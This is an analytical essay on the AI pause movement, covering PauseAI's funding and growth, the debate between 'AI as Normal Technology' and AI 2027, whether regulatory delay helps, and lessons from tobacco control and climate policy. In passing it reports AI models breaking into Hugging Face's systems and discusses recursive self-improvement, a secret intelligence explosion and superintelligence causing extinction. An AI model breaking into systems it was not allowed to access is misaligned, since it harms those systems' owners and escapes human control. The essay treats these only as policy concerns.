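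PauseAI spent under $600,000 between 2023 and the middle of 2026, while the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 alone. PauseAI's spending produced groups in more than 15 countries, about 200 volunteer applications a month, and a French chapter with more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff. Twelve national groups ran a joint campaign around an AI summit in India and sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries.

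PauseAI's clearest claim to have changed a company's conduct involves Google DeepMind. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, that accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. A news report on the letter established that the company hadn't given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced Google, though the company may have had other reasons.

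Some of the achievements are smaller than they first appear. PauseAI UK screened a documentary in Parliament about a Californian AI bill, and Miller recalled two MPs and one member of the Lords attending. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who joined the February 2026 march out of concern for AI's current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. Someone who was there disagreed, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

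The march was an advance in turnout. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that a PauseAI protest the previous summer drew only a few dozen people, and that Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day of the march. Many came out of concern about data centres or AI's effect on artists. According to PauseAI (2026), the marchers demanded that the heads of leading AI companies publicly support a pause.

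In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes said their money would run out in October. They needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce "a large, aligned and effective movement" in under two years. This is a fundraiser's forecast, and nobody has tested it. PauseAI was still organising in late November, though it isn't clear whether new grants or unpaid volunteers kept it going.

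### The growth problem

Miller has suggested that success in Britain might mean PauseAI UK having 10,000 dedicated volunteers, enough for every MP to face a group of constituents who write, request meetings and turn up. In spring 2026 it had about 20 people who spent more than three hours a month on work behind the scenes. Growing from 20 to 10,000 would take about nine doublings. Miller roughly estimated that the group's protests doubled in size every seven months. If the number of volunteers grew at that rate, it would reach 10,000 in a little over five years, around the middle of 2031.

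Both inputs are shaky. The figure of 20 leaves out people who come to events but don't help run the group, and Miller counted perhaps 100 of them who attend fairly reliably. The target of 10,000 includes such people, because Miller would count anyone who gives five hours a month as dedicated, including time at protests. Some of the 100 presumably give less than that, so the right starting number is probably between 20 and 100.

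The seven-month doubling time is calculated from turnout at marches, and the number of volunteers may not grow at the same rate. Turnout rose from about 20 in late 2023 to about 300 in February 2026, which is one doubling every seven months. But Pull the Plug brought about half of the February crowd, and counting only the other 150 marchers gives a doubling time of about nine months. Miller thought 150 was too low, since many people had come for both groups, and said that nobody should treat seven months as a precise number.

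The march on 21 November may be evidence to the contrary. PauseAI called it its largest to date, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). If the higher estimate of 1,000 people is right, turnout doubled about every five months after February. The lower estimate of "hundreds" would fit doubling every seven months, which predicts about 700 people.

| Volunteers at the start | Years to reach 10,000, doubling every 5 months | Every 7 months | Every 9 months |
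|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Even the most favourable of these cases doesn't reach 10,000 volunteers until early 2029. Miller replies that the movement's growth should be measured against AI progress, not calendar years. PauseAI UK assumes that people differ in how much evidence they need before they worry about superhuman AI, with most near the middle of a bell curve. Each advance in AI convinces a few more, so the movement grows quickly if AI improves quickly and has longer to grow if AI slows down. Miller put the chance of reaching 10,000 volunteers before AI transforms society at 20% with the staff and funding PauseAI UK then had, and at about 50% with ten staff.

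This is a reasonable answer to anyone who projects a fixed doubling time. It doesn't show that the movement will be large enough in time, because that depends on how much evidence most people need. If they worry only after AI has done something terrible, the movement's fastest growth will come very late. And although news can frighten people overnight, training an organiser or passing a law still takes months, however fast AI is improving.

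Miller's other scenario depends on a whirlwind. PauseAI UK keeps doubling the size of its protests, then an AI disaster alarms millions of people, and a million of them march on Westminster. If the February crowd of 300 doubled every seven months, it would reach about 10,000 by early 2029 and a million only at the end of 2032. For a million people to march in early 2029, the disaster would have to multiply the crowd a hundredfold.

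A commenter gave the doubling a 50% chance of continuing, a big enough warning a 10% chance, and a government response a 10% chance, for a total of 0.5%. Miller objected that the last two are linked, since a government would be fairly likely to act after such a warning, and put the chance of the warning at 30%. If "fairly likely" means 50%, the total rises to 7.5%. Neither had data for these numbers, and they disagree mostly about whether a frightened government would do what the marchers ask.

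### Whether an early start helps

A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that small early protests achieve much. The commenter had taken part in two campaigns that grew large quickly, one against SOPA, a US bill on online piracy, and one against a new railway station in the commenter's German hometown. Their core organisers hadn't held a series of small protests first. The commenter's best guess was that a protest movement that goes many months without substantial growth is unlikely to start growing, so starting it earlier isn't worth much. Early protests might even do slight harm, if people get used to dismissing the cause.

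Another commenter replied that the railway protest did have a history. Southern Germany had seen environmental protests for decades, so people there already knew how to organise against a big construction project. The objector agreed that such traditions matter, but said they mostly don't look like years of small protests on the same subject.

The other commenter also compared countries after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The news was the same everywhere, but Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, saw mass protests, while almost nothing happened in countries without such a movement. This is probably the best example in favour of building early. The comparison is loose, though, because Germany also had a strong Green party and a long political fight over nuclear power. It also shows the value of a broad, decades-old movement more than that of a small new one.

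PauseAI UK's history counts against the objector's rule. About as many people came to its protest in May 2024 as in November 2023, and fewer came in February 2025, when Miller was busy and put less work into it. Anyone applying the rule then would have judged the group a failure after fifteen months without growth. Attendance rose to about 75 in June 2025 and to hundreds the next year.

Pull the Plug is better evidence for the objector. A former film-industry story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, set it up at the end of 2025, according to Transformer. Within about three months it brought as many people to the February march as PauseAI UK did after nearly three years of work. Experience from Extinction Rebellion presumably helped. Skills also carried over from older campaigns in the German case, which suggests that an AI movement could borrow much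 of its capacity when the need arises.

AI activism seemed to surge in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Miller told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown fairly steadily for three years, and then "suddenly last week it has all completely changed."

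The group's volunteers held an emergency protest outside Downing Street within days. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes one of the organisers, Laiba Rehman, who had put an astrophysics degree on hold to work on AI safety. Because PauseAI already had a name and a website, the tens of thousands of people who wanted to do something had somewhere to sign up. A group founded that week would have struggled to do the same.

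It's less clear that the protest moved any politicians. Several days before it took place, more than 70 parliamentarians were already pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, said the government needed to "heed the warnings", but Foot reports that she meant warnings from people at the forefront of developing AI. Neither case required an organised constituency, though neither had produced a law.

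Most of the new supporters didn't march. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,000 people at the November rally were at most one in twenty of them, even if every marcher was a new recruit. Some of the others may live far from London or have written to their MPs. Mills reports that Pull the Plug marched to Downing Street again two weeks later, this time with Extinction Rebellion, and that hundreds of people called for state controls on AI and on data centre growth. Da Rui and Fournes had said in the summer that newcomers were already arriving faster than the federation could take them in.

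## The view that step-by-step advocacy can still work

If PauseAI UK reached 10,000 volunteers in 2031, that would be too late if superintelligence arrived by 2028, but early if AI changes society over several decades, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect. Even if time is short, supporters of a pause have another reason to persist, because a movement can slow AI down or make it somewhat safer without winning everything it asks for. These arguments are separate. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is time for ordinary politics, but they also think most ways of holding AI back would do more harm than good.

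### Why AI might take decades to change society

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is "normal" in the sense of being comparable to electricity or the internet, not in the sense of being minor. They distinguish three stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or application, turns those methods into products. In diffusion, people and firms adopt the products, which can require new working habits, norms and laws. Methods may improve very quickly, but they think AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, and that diffusion takes decades.

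Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Progress is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because it could lose any number of games without doing harm. Driverless cars needed more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put them on harder roads until they could handle easier ones. In hospitals, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had been using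 the doctor's diagnosis.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a slow campaign has time to work and many places to apply pressure. They point to garment factories, steamboats, mines and aircraft, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the cost. Norm-shifting strategies aim for changes like the one in car safety. In the early decades of the car, people didn't think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility, and today's standards took over a century to develop.

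However, Narayanan and Kapoor want different policies from most AI safety campaigners. They favour resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rather improve spam filters and browser security than rely on the model to refuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they also propose screening synthetic DNA orders and using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. An incremental campaign could win these measures one at a time. They reject nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can have powerful AI, because it concentrates power and fails completely if its single point of control fails. So their argument supports the movement's methods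 much more than its demand for a pause.

It also has a gap, which they acknowledge in the 2026 essay. A company has to reorganise before AI makes it much more productive, but an attacker can misuse a capable model without waiting for anyone to adopt it. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on defenders keeping up, as defenders eventually did when automated tools for finding software flaws became freely available. Hospitals and power grids could have little time even if the wider economy takes decades to change.

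### Careless users and the companies themselves

The AI Futures Project replied within months. The group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent. Its reply argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious institutions, although the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT today. The reply cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. X had just updated its chatbot, Grok, with so little testing that Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

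*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) answered that "deployment is not diffusion", and that what matters is how much people use AI and for what. It cited an American Medical Association survey that also found most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. The 76% and the 12% may both be accurate, since a "clinical decision" can cover much more than a diagnosis. These figures describe the chatbots of 2024 and 2025, so they are poor evidence of how people use AI agents now.

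The more serious objection is that slow diffusion may not matter if AI companies are the first to use their own models. They face little regulation, they know how to use AI, and they want it to speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project expects this to lead, within two to ten years, to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Superintelligence could then arrive while most hospitals were still using older software.

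Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a self-improving AI would face external limits, such as the need to learn from real-world experience. But they wrote in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. By July 2026 this caveat had become central to the argument. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August essay that found in two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. This is compatible with Amodei's September warning about AI speeding up its own development, because agents can do a lot of the engineering while people still choose the research. But the finding only covers what agents can't do yet, so it is weak support for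 a plan that needs decades.

Even if advanced AI is decades away, the AI Futures Project sees no reason to wait. People now wish earlier generations had built more houses and nuclear power stations and prescribed fewer antibiotics. If the crisis is 50 years off, a campaign started today could spare the next generation a similar regret.

### Delay as a result in itself

Pause advocates want regulation because it slows companies down, which is what companies usually complain about. Some of them cite the US National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies assess the environmental effects of certain projects before construction. The agencies only have to document the effects, yet they take 3.4 years on average to complete an assessment and spend an estimated $1 billion a year on assessments. A few extra years looked like an enormous gain to people who thought catastrophe might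 be five years away.

A delay also helps people outside the campaign that won it. It gives alignment researchers more time to study current models, diplomats more time to negotiate, and governments more time to hire people who can test AI. Campaigners don't need to know which of these efforts will succeed, since researchers will still have the extra years even if diplomats never sign a treaty.

The value of those years depends on what people can do with them, which was Amodei's objection to slowing down in 2023. Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) highlights a similar worry from a conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A movement can partly address this, since much of its work is explaining the stakes. But a pause that starts long before anyone is ready to use it could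 end before it helps.

The comparison with environmental review is weaker than it looks, because an agency can't build a road while assessing it, but a company can use a model that is awaiting release approval to develop the next one. If the AI Futures Project is right that the danger begins inside the companies, a review before release would come too late, and the review would have to cover training and internal use as well. If the harm comes from deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a review before release would provide meaningful extra time.

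The slow government procedures that pause advocates admire can also work against them. Narayanan and Kapoor blame decades of "creeping proceduralism" for the US government's failure to invest in resilience. Campaigners who want the government to delay AI with paperwork may also need it to secure a power grid quickly.

### Who a delay has to bind

Delaying one AI company can set back advanced AI by a much shorter time than the delay itself, because the company's rivals can keep working. An environmental review of a bridge is different, because nobody else can build that bridge while its owner waits.

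A rule that holds back only some developers can delay dangerous AI by no more than their lead over the nearest developer it doesn't cover, assuming that developer keeps going at the same pace. If that developer is three months behind, holding the others back for 3.4 years delays dangerous AI by only three months. By Amodei's account, US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stops alone would delay it by a few months at most. A US law could delay it by no more than the American lead over everyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimates that rival states can match the most capable models within months, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind. On those figures, a law that binds only American companies would delay dangerous AI by less than a year, however long it held them back.

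The formula is rough because the outsider's pace may change. Developers who copy the leaders' methods would slow down if the leaders stopped, but money and researchers might move to countries that carried on. Theft could remove the lead entirely. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and has joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a model midway through an intelligence explosion, and American companies would be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Campaigners for delay therefore have to care about computer security, which is hard to explain in a slogan.

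A longer delay would need China's cooperation. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts, but they agree that if safety requires a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China. The length of the delay also depends on exemptions. The AI Futures Project says that most proposed AI safety rules have tried to exempt open-source projects, and it is happy to focus on large companies because it expects them to reach dangerous capabilities well before open-source developers do. That approach works while the gap is wide, but if open-weight models really are only months behind, the exemption would limit the delay to those months.

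Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with campaigners about whether governments could enforce such a rule. Nuclear nonproliferation has been very expensive, but governments could at least control enriched uranium. PauseAI hopes they can control advanced chips in the same way, since so few companies make them. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent of uranium in AI, because the techniques are widely known. Chip controls can hold back the training of new models, but they do little about models people have already downloaded.

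Even a halt that bound everyone could end badly. If governments capped the computing used for training while researchers kept improving algorithms, the first company to resume at full scale might make a sudden leap in capability. To avoid this, pause advocates have suggested raising the cap on a fixed schedule, which gives up some of the delay to make the ending safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor think most effort should go into resilience because restrictions gain only months. But they accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. Even people who reject a pause could therefore count a short delay as a success, provided that hospitals and software companies use it to fix their systems.

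### Wins that fall short of a pause

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and that whistleblowers and outside researchers need better legal protection. They also agreed that government needs more technical expertise and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

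Winning only these things would achieve something on either forecast. They would be early steps in a long campaign if AI develops slowly, and would improve the chance that people outside the companies find out in time if it develops fast. They would also help settle which forecast is right, since much of the evidence about AI-driven research is inside the companies. A disclosure rule is useful from the first report, unlike a half-negotiated treaty.

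Demanding a pause may help win these smaller measures by making them look moderate. Pause advocates draw this lesson from animal welfare, where the Good Food Institute welcomed Tyson Foods' investment in a meat-substitute startup while the Humane League campaigned against Tyson. By this reasoning, companies will open their models to evaluators more readily if the alternative is a public fight. But Tyson may have invested for commercial reasons, so the case shows only that friendly and hostile campaigns can coexist.

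Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if advocates can't win the measures both camps support, there is little hope for anything more radical. By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers, all of which both camps already supported.

### If the developers are right

According to the Asterisk statement, major AI companies say they will automate AI research and reach superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in that statement that if developers build and deploy AI within a decade that matches the best humans at virtually everything, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". There would then be no case for a campaign lasting decades. Better defences for hospitals would still help against human attackers, but the AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary security would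 stop a superintelligence.

Advocates of delay could keep their goal but would have to give up most of the usual ways of reaching it. If two years remain, a single delay of 3.4 years leaves 5.4, which is too short for a campaign that needs ten. Reviewing every new model for 3.4 years would add about 20 years over the six generations in Häggström's example. But a movement would have to win the first review within the original two years and get it to bind at least the United States and China, which leaves no time to collect local ordinances and build on them.

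## Why tobacco control and climate action took so long

People who say that movements need decades usually have tobacco in mind. The obstacles to tobacco control kept changing during the 34 years between the Surgeon General's 1964 report and the 1998 settlement. Some causes of the delay, such as nicotine addiction, have no close equivalent in AI, but others already affect AI policy in Washington.

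### Fourteen years to settle the science

The delay began well before the first U.S. Surgeon General's report on smoking in 1964. In 1950 two research teams, Wynder and Graham in the United States and Doll and Hill in Britain, linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing patients with similar people who didn't have the disease. Critics questioned that method, so researchers also began to follow large groups of smokers and non-smokers over time. In June 1954 the American Cancer Society announced results for 180,000 older men. Heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar non-smokers, according to the Surgeon General's official fifty-year history, *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014).

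So it took about four years to get strong evidence and another ten to get an official verdict. The industry caused part of the delay. Americans briefly smoked less in 1953 and 1954, when the first findings made the news. In December 1953 the heads of the big tobacco companies met and planned a joint response with the advertising firm Hill & Knowlton. They published a nationwide statement about their commitment to public health and founded a research body whose first head publicly doubted the evidence. They also marketed filter cigarettes more heavily. The U.S. Surgeon General's *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States* reports that filters went from under 1% of the market in 1952 to 73% in 1968, although nobody had shown that they reduced the risk of cancer. In a 1954 poll, 83% of Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41% believed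 it.

Many doctors also held back, and plenty of them smoked. In meetings "filled with smoke", lay members of the American Cancer Society's board blocked the physicians who wanted the society to go further. In a 1959 journal article, Surgeon General Leroy Burney named smoking as the main cause of the rise in lung cancer. A few weeks later, the same journal ran an editorial that said neither side had enough evidence.

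Burney's successor, Luther Terry, tried to make the next report harder to dismiss. He let medical associations, government agencies and the industry's Tobacco Institute strike names from the list of possible committee members, and excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. The committee worked from 1962 to 1964. Its main finding matched that of earlier reviews, but the extra time gave it an authority they had lacked.

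### A weak law that blocked stronger ones

The 1964 report called for "appropriate remedial action" but didn't say what that should be. Terry had planned a second group to recommend policies, but this never fully materialised. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, acted first and ruled that cigarette packs must carry warnings and that it would regulate tobacco advertising strictly.

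Congress replaced that ruling with a law in 1965. The law required a weaker warning, that smoking "may be hazardous", and barred the commission and every other federal, state or city authority from further restricting cigarette advertising until mid-1969. This preemption delayed the campaign by four years. Terry later called the law a "hoax on the American people".

In 1967 the lawyer John Banzhaf persuaded the Federal Communications Commission that broadcasters who ran cigarette adverts also had to give airtime to the case against smoking. The three big networks aired 1,300 anti-smoking messages in 1968, and average consumption fell from 4,197 cigarettes per adult in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. This looked like a bigger win, but it meant broadcasters no longer had to run the anti-smoking messages, and consumption rose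 again. The tobacco companies moved their money into magazines, where the five largest spent $62 million in 1970 and $152 million in 1976. A study of major magazines found that they cut their coverage of smoking and health by 65% in the years after the broadcast ban.

Sarah Milov, the historian who wrote *The Cigarette: A Political History*, told Marketplace that smoking dipped after the 1964 Surgeon General's report but recovered by the following year, and that people misremember 1964 as the turning point. Her account fits the figures for consumption per adult, which didn't begin a steady annual decline until 1973. The share of adults who smoked did start to fall from 1965, but only by about half a percentage point a year, according to the U.S. Surgeon General. Some people were quitting, while those who continued smoked at least as much as before. The report was authoritative and enormously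 publicised, but it changed behaviour very little by itself.

### Changing what was normal, town by town

Milov credits the change to nonsmokers. In 1970 Clara Gouin, a stay-at-home mother in Maryland, and a few friends decided to remove the ashtrays from their homes, which was then considered rude to guests. They founded Group Against Smoking Pollution (GASP), and within a year it had sent out more than 500 kits for starting new chapters.

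The campaigners had very little scientific evidence. Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld called for a ban on smoking in restaurants, theatres and planes in 1971, but the next year's official report still described the health risks to bystanders as unknown. However, many people silently agreed with the campaigners. In a 1970 survey, 58% of men and 72% of women who had never smoked thought smoking should be allowed in fewer public places. GASP only had to make that existing opinion acceptable to say aloud. PauseAI's leaders hope for the same effect when they talk about preference cascades, and GASP's campaign is a better example than any they give.

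Local campaigns got results quickly. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, Minnesota required no-smoking zones in buildings open to the public in 1975, and Berkeley limited smoking in restaurants in 1977. Donna Shimp, an office worker who wore a gas mask at her desk, sued New Jersey Bell and won a smoke-free workplace in 1976. The U.S. Surgeon General's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries* points out that the company already kept smoke away from its sensitive office equipment. Meanwhile, bills on non-smokers' rights repeatedly failed in Congress. Milov says the federal government spent most of the century regulating on the industry's behalf, and that the companies found town councils harder to stop.

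Evidence about second-hand smoke came about a decade after the movement began. In 1981 a large Japanese study linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The tobacco industry arranged critical letters to the journal, paid for research meant to find bias in the study, and took out newspaper adverts against it. In 1986 the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that second-hand smoke could cause lung cancer in healthy adults. Between 1985 and 1988 the number of communities with laws against smoking in public nearly quadrupled, to more than 300. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights two years later.

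### Under five years in court

Smokers sued tobacco companies for decades before any company paid them damages. The Los Angeles Times' *Untested Theory Becoming Tobacco Firms' Top Threat* (1996) reports that the companies argued smokers had made a personal choice and accepted the risk. Grady Carter, the first smoker to be paid, waited ten years. He sued Brown & Williamson in 1991, won $750,000 in 1996 and received it in 2001, once the company had run out of appeals.

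Mike Lewis, a Mississippi lawyer, thought of a way past the defence in May 1993, after visiting a sick smoker in hospital. The state had paid to treat such patients through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, so it could sue for its costs. "The state of Mississippi didn't smoke cigarettes," as its attorney general, Mike Moore, put it. Moore filed the suit on 23 May 1994 and asked for $940 million. Frontline's *States' Medicaid Lawsuits* lists some forty later suits, most of them from 1996 and 1997.

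The companies' secrets came out during the same years. In 1994 an anonymous whistleblower leaked a few thousand pages from Brown & Williamson, including studies of how addictive nicotine was. Someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a set to a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Brown & Williamson sued to remove it from the university's library, but according to UCSF, the courts refused. Also in 1994, seven tobacco chief executives told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive, and a photograph of them with their right hands raised drew ridicule across the country.

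Then, in March 1996, Liggett broke with the other tobacco companies and settled with five states. A year later it settled with more than twenty and agreed to release internal documents. In June 1997 the rest of the industry agreed to pay $368.5 billion in a deal that needed congressional approval. The Senate rejected it after demands for money grew beyond what the companies would accept. According to the American Cancer Society's *Advances in Tobacco Control*, the four largest manufacturers and 46 states signed a revised version, the Master Settlement Agreement, in November 1998. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls this version "much watered-down". The other four states had already settled separately. The agreement came four and a half years after the first state lawsuit.

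The companies agreed to pay the states $206 billion through 2025, with further payments for as long as they sell cigarettes. According to the Vermont Attorney General's *Tobacco Settlement Highlights* (2019), they also gave up billboards, adverts on public transport, cartoon characters and branded clothing. They had to close the Tobacco Institute and two research bodies, put their court documents online, and stop opposing state and local laws meant to keep tobacco from minors. But the companies went on selling cigarettes, and most states soon spent the money on things other than tobacco control. The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco in the 1990s and lost in the Supreme Court. Congress gave it that power in 2009, more than forty years after health officials had dismissed the idea, saying the public would never accept it.

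### What the 34 years measure

The 1965 to 2009 smoking rates in this table come from the American Lung Association's *Adult Smoking Rate Trends By Sex, Race, and Age*. The latest figure comes from *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026), a summary of the official national health survey.

| Year | US adults who smoked | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% | Congress passes the warning label law |
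| 1970 | 37.4% | Gouin and friends start GASP |
| 1990 | 25.5% | Nearly all domestic flights become smoke-free |
| 1998 | 24.1% | States and companies sign the settlement |
| 2009 | 20.6% | Congress gives the FDA power over tobacco |
| 2025 | 9.1% | Latest estimate |

Smoking fell by about 18 percentage points in the 33 years before the settlement and by 15 in the 27 years after it, or slightly more than half a point a year in both periods. The settlement was a legal milestone in the middle of this long decline, so 34 years is an odd measure of how long the campaign took. The first useful results came sooner, and the goal still hasn't been reached, since the American Cancer Society's *Tobacco Use* counts 25 million American adults who still smoke.

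It also measures the time from a government report. Counting instead from the organised start of GASP's campaign, the first state law came after three years, a city limited smoking in restaurants after seven, and almost every domestic flight was smoke-free after twenty. The state lawsuits were a separate campaign with a different method, and they took under five years. They were quick partly because, by the time Moore went to court, the medical evidence was overwhelming and most of the public had turned against the industry.

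Earlier cigarette bans lacked that groundwork and didn't last. In the first two decades of the twentieth century, temperance campaigners got fifteen states to ban the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes. Shopkeepers got around the bans by charging a high price for matches and giving cigarettes away with them. Then, during the First World War, the army put cigarettes in soldiers' rations, the Red Cross sent more, and opposing smoking came to seem like opposing the troops. The states repealed their bans one after another, ending with Kansas in 1927. The laws had passed quickly, but most people didn't share the view of smoking behind them.

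### Which of these delays AI has too

The biggest difference between tobacco control and a limit on training frontier AI is how many people have to change. More than two in five American adults smoked in 1965, and the rate could fall only as fast as individuals quit, died or never started. Addiction made quitting hard, and the government didn't say plainly that cigarettes were addictive until 1988. A limit on training frontier AI wouldn't require the public to give anything up, because people could keep using existing models. It would have to bind a few companies and the states that host them. *Notes from the other existential risk* counts "a handful of frontier labs and a dozen or two states that matter". The closest parallel in tobacco control is the settlement, which four companies signed, and it happened faster than the rest.

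This is the best reason I can find in the tobacco record for thinking that AI campaigners might need less time.

It applies only to limits on building AI. A campaign over how teachers, doctors or office workers use AI would have to change the habits of millions of people, much as anti-smoking campaigns did.

Frontier AI companies are few, but that doesn't make them easy to influence. The settlement let the tobacco companies keep their main business, whereas a pause on frontier AI would stop the AI companies from pursuing theirs. Local wins also help AI campaigners less. Anti-smoking campaigners could collect small wins for twenty years because each one protected somebody straight away. When Berkeley limited smoking in restaurants, for example, its diners breathed cleaner air whatever other cities did. If a town refuses a data centre, the company can build it elsewhere, and the town's residents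 face the same risk from the finished model.

Manufactured doubt is less of an obstacle for AI campaigners than it was for tobacco and climate campaigners. In a 1966 survey, well over half of smokers thought that most people wouldn't believe smoking was harmful until the industry admitted it. The heads of several AI companies have already made that kind of admission. Second Thoughts lists this among the advantages AI safety has over climate campaigning, since for a long time few people in the oil business would acknowledge the problem. But AI companies' political committees can fight regulation without denying the danger, and some of the doubt about AI is honest. Epidemiologists could count deaths among smokers, but nobody can count deaths from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and researchers such as Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the danger without industry prompting. The science of smoking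 took fourteen years to settle, and a similar delay may hurt AI campaigners more than a repeat of any other part of the tobacco story.

Much of the evidence about how fast AI is improving itself is inside the companies, as the tobacco industry's hidden documents were. Getting such evidence out through leaks and lawsuits can take a long time. Jeffrey Wigand, a Brown & Williamson insider, signed a confidentiality agreement in November 1993, according to PBS, and gave evidence in Mississippi's case two years later. AI companies are more open than tobacco companies were, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in itself. Still, laws on disclosure and whistleblowers would bring evidence out early, rather than after the four decades it took tobacco lawyers.

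Courts might treat some victims of AI better than they treated smokers. Hugging Face never chose to have another company's models break into its systems, so nobody could say it had accepted the risk. But Mississippi could sue only because it had already paid smokers' hospital bills. Fear of lawsuits may make companies more careful, but courts can make them pay only after the harm has happened, which would be too late if AI caused human extinction.

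The 1965 law is the closest parallel. A frightened industry accepted a mild national rule and got protection from stricter ones, and the effects outlasted the four-year freeze. In 2007 California's highest court found that the federal labelling law barred a claim that the Joe Camel cartoon adverts had targeted minors. The company had already dropped the character in a settlement, so the ruling did little damage, but it shows how broadly a preemption clause can apply. Congress faces the same choice about whether to preempt state AI laws. Campaigners who accept preemption in return for a first federal law could lose years, unless the clause is narrow or expires soon.

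Voluntary promises can cause similar delays. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document from a large UK-based tobacco company, showing that the industry knew its voluntary agreements didn't work. Companies promoted them to head off binding rules and gain access to governments. AI companies that let in outside evaluators may well be sincere, but a law requiring them to do so would remove the need to guess whether they are.

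AI campaigners also face an obstacle that tobacco's opponents didn't, because AI could offer more than the pleasure and tax revenue that cigarettes did. It might cure diseases, and governments want it for their economies and armies.

### Climate since 1988

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) the same year. In 1992 they agreed on a framework convention that set no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Copenhagen summit of 2009 collapsed, partly because China refused binding targets. Nearly every country signed up to the Paris Agreement of 2015, which let each choose its own target.

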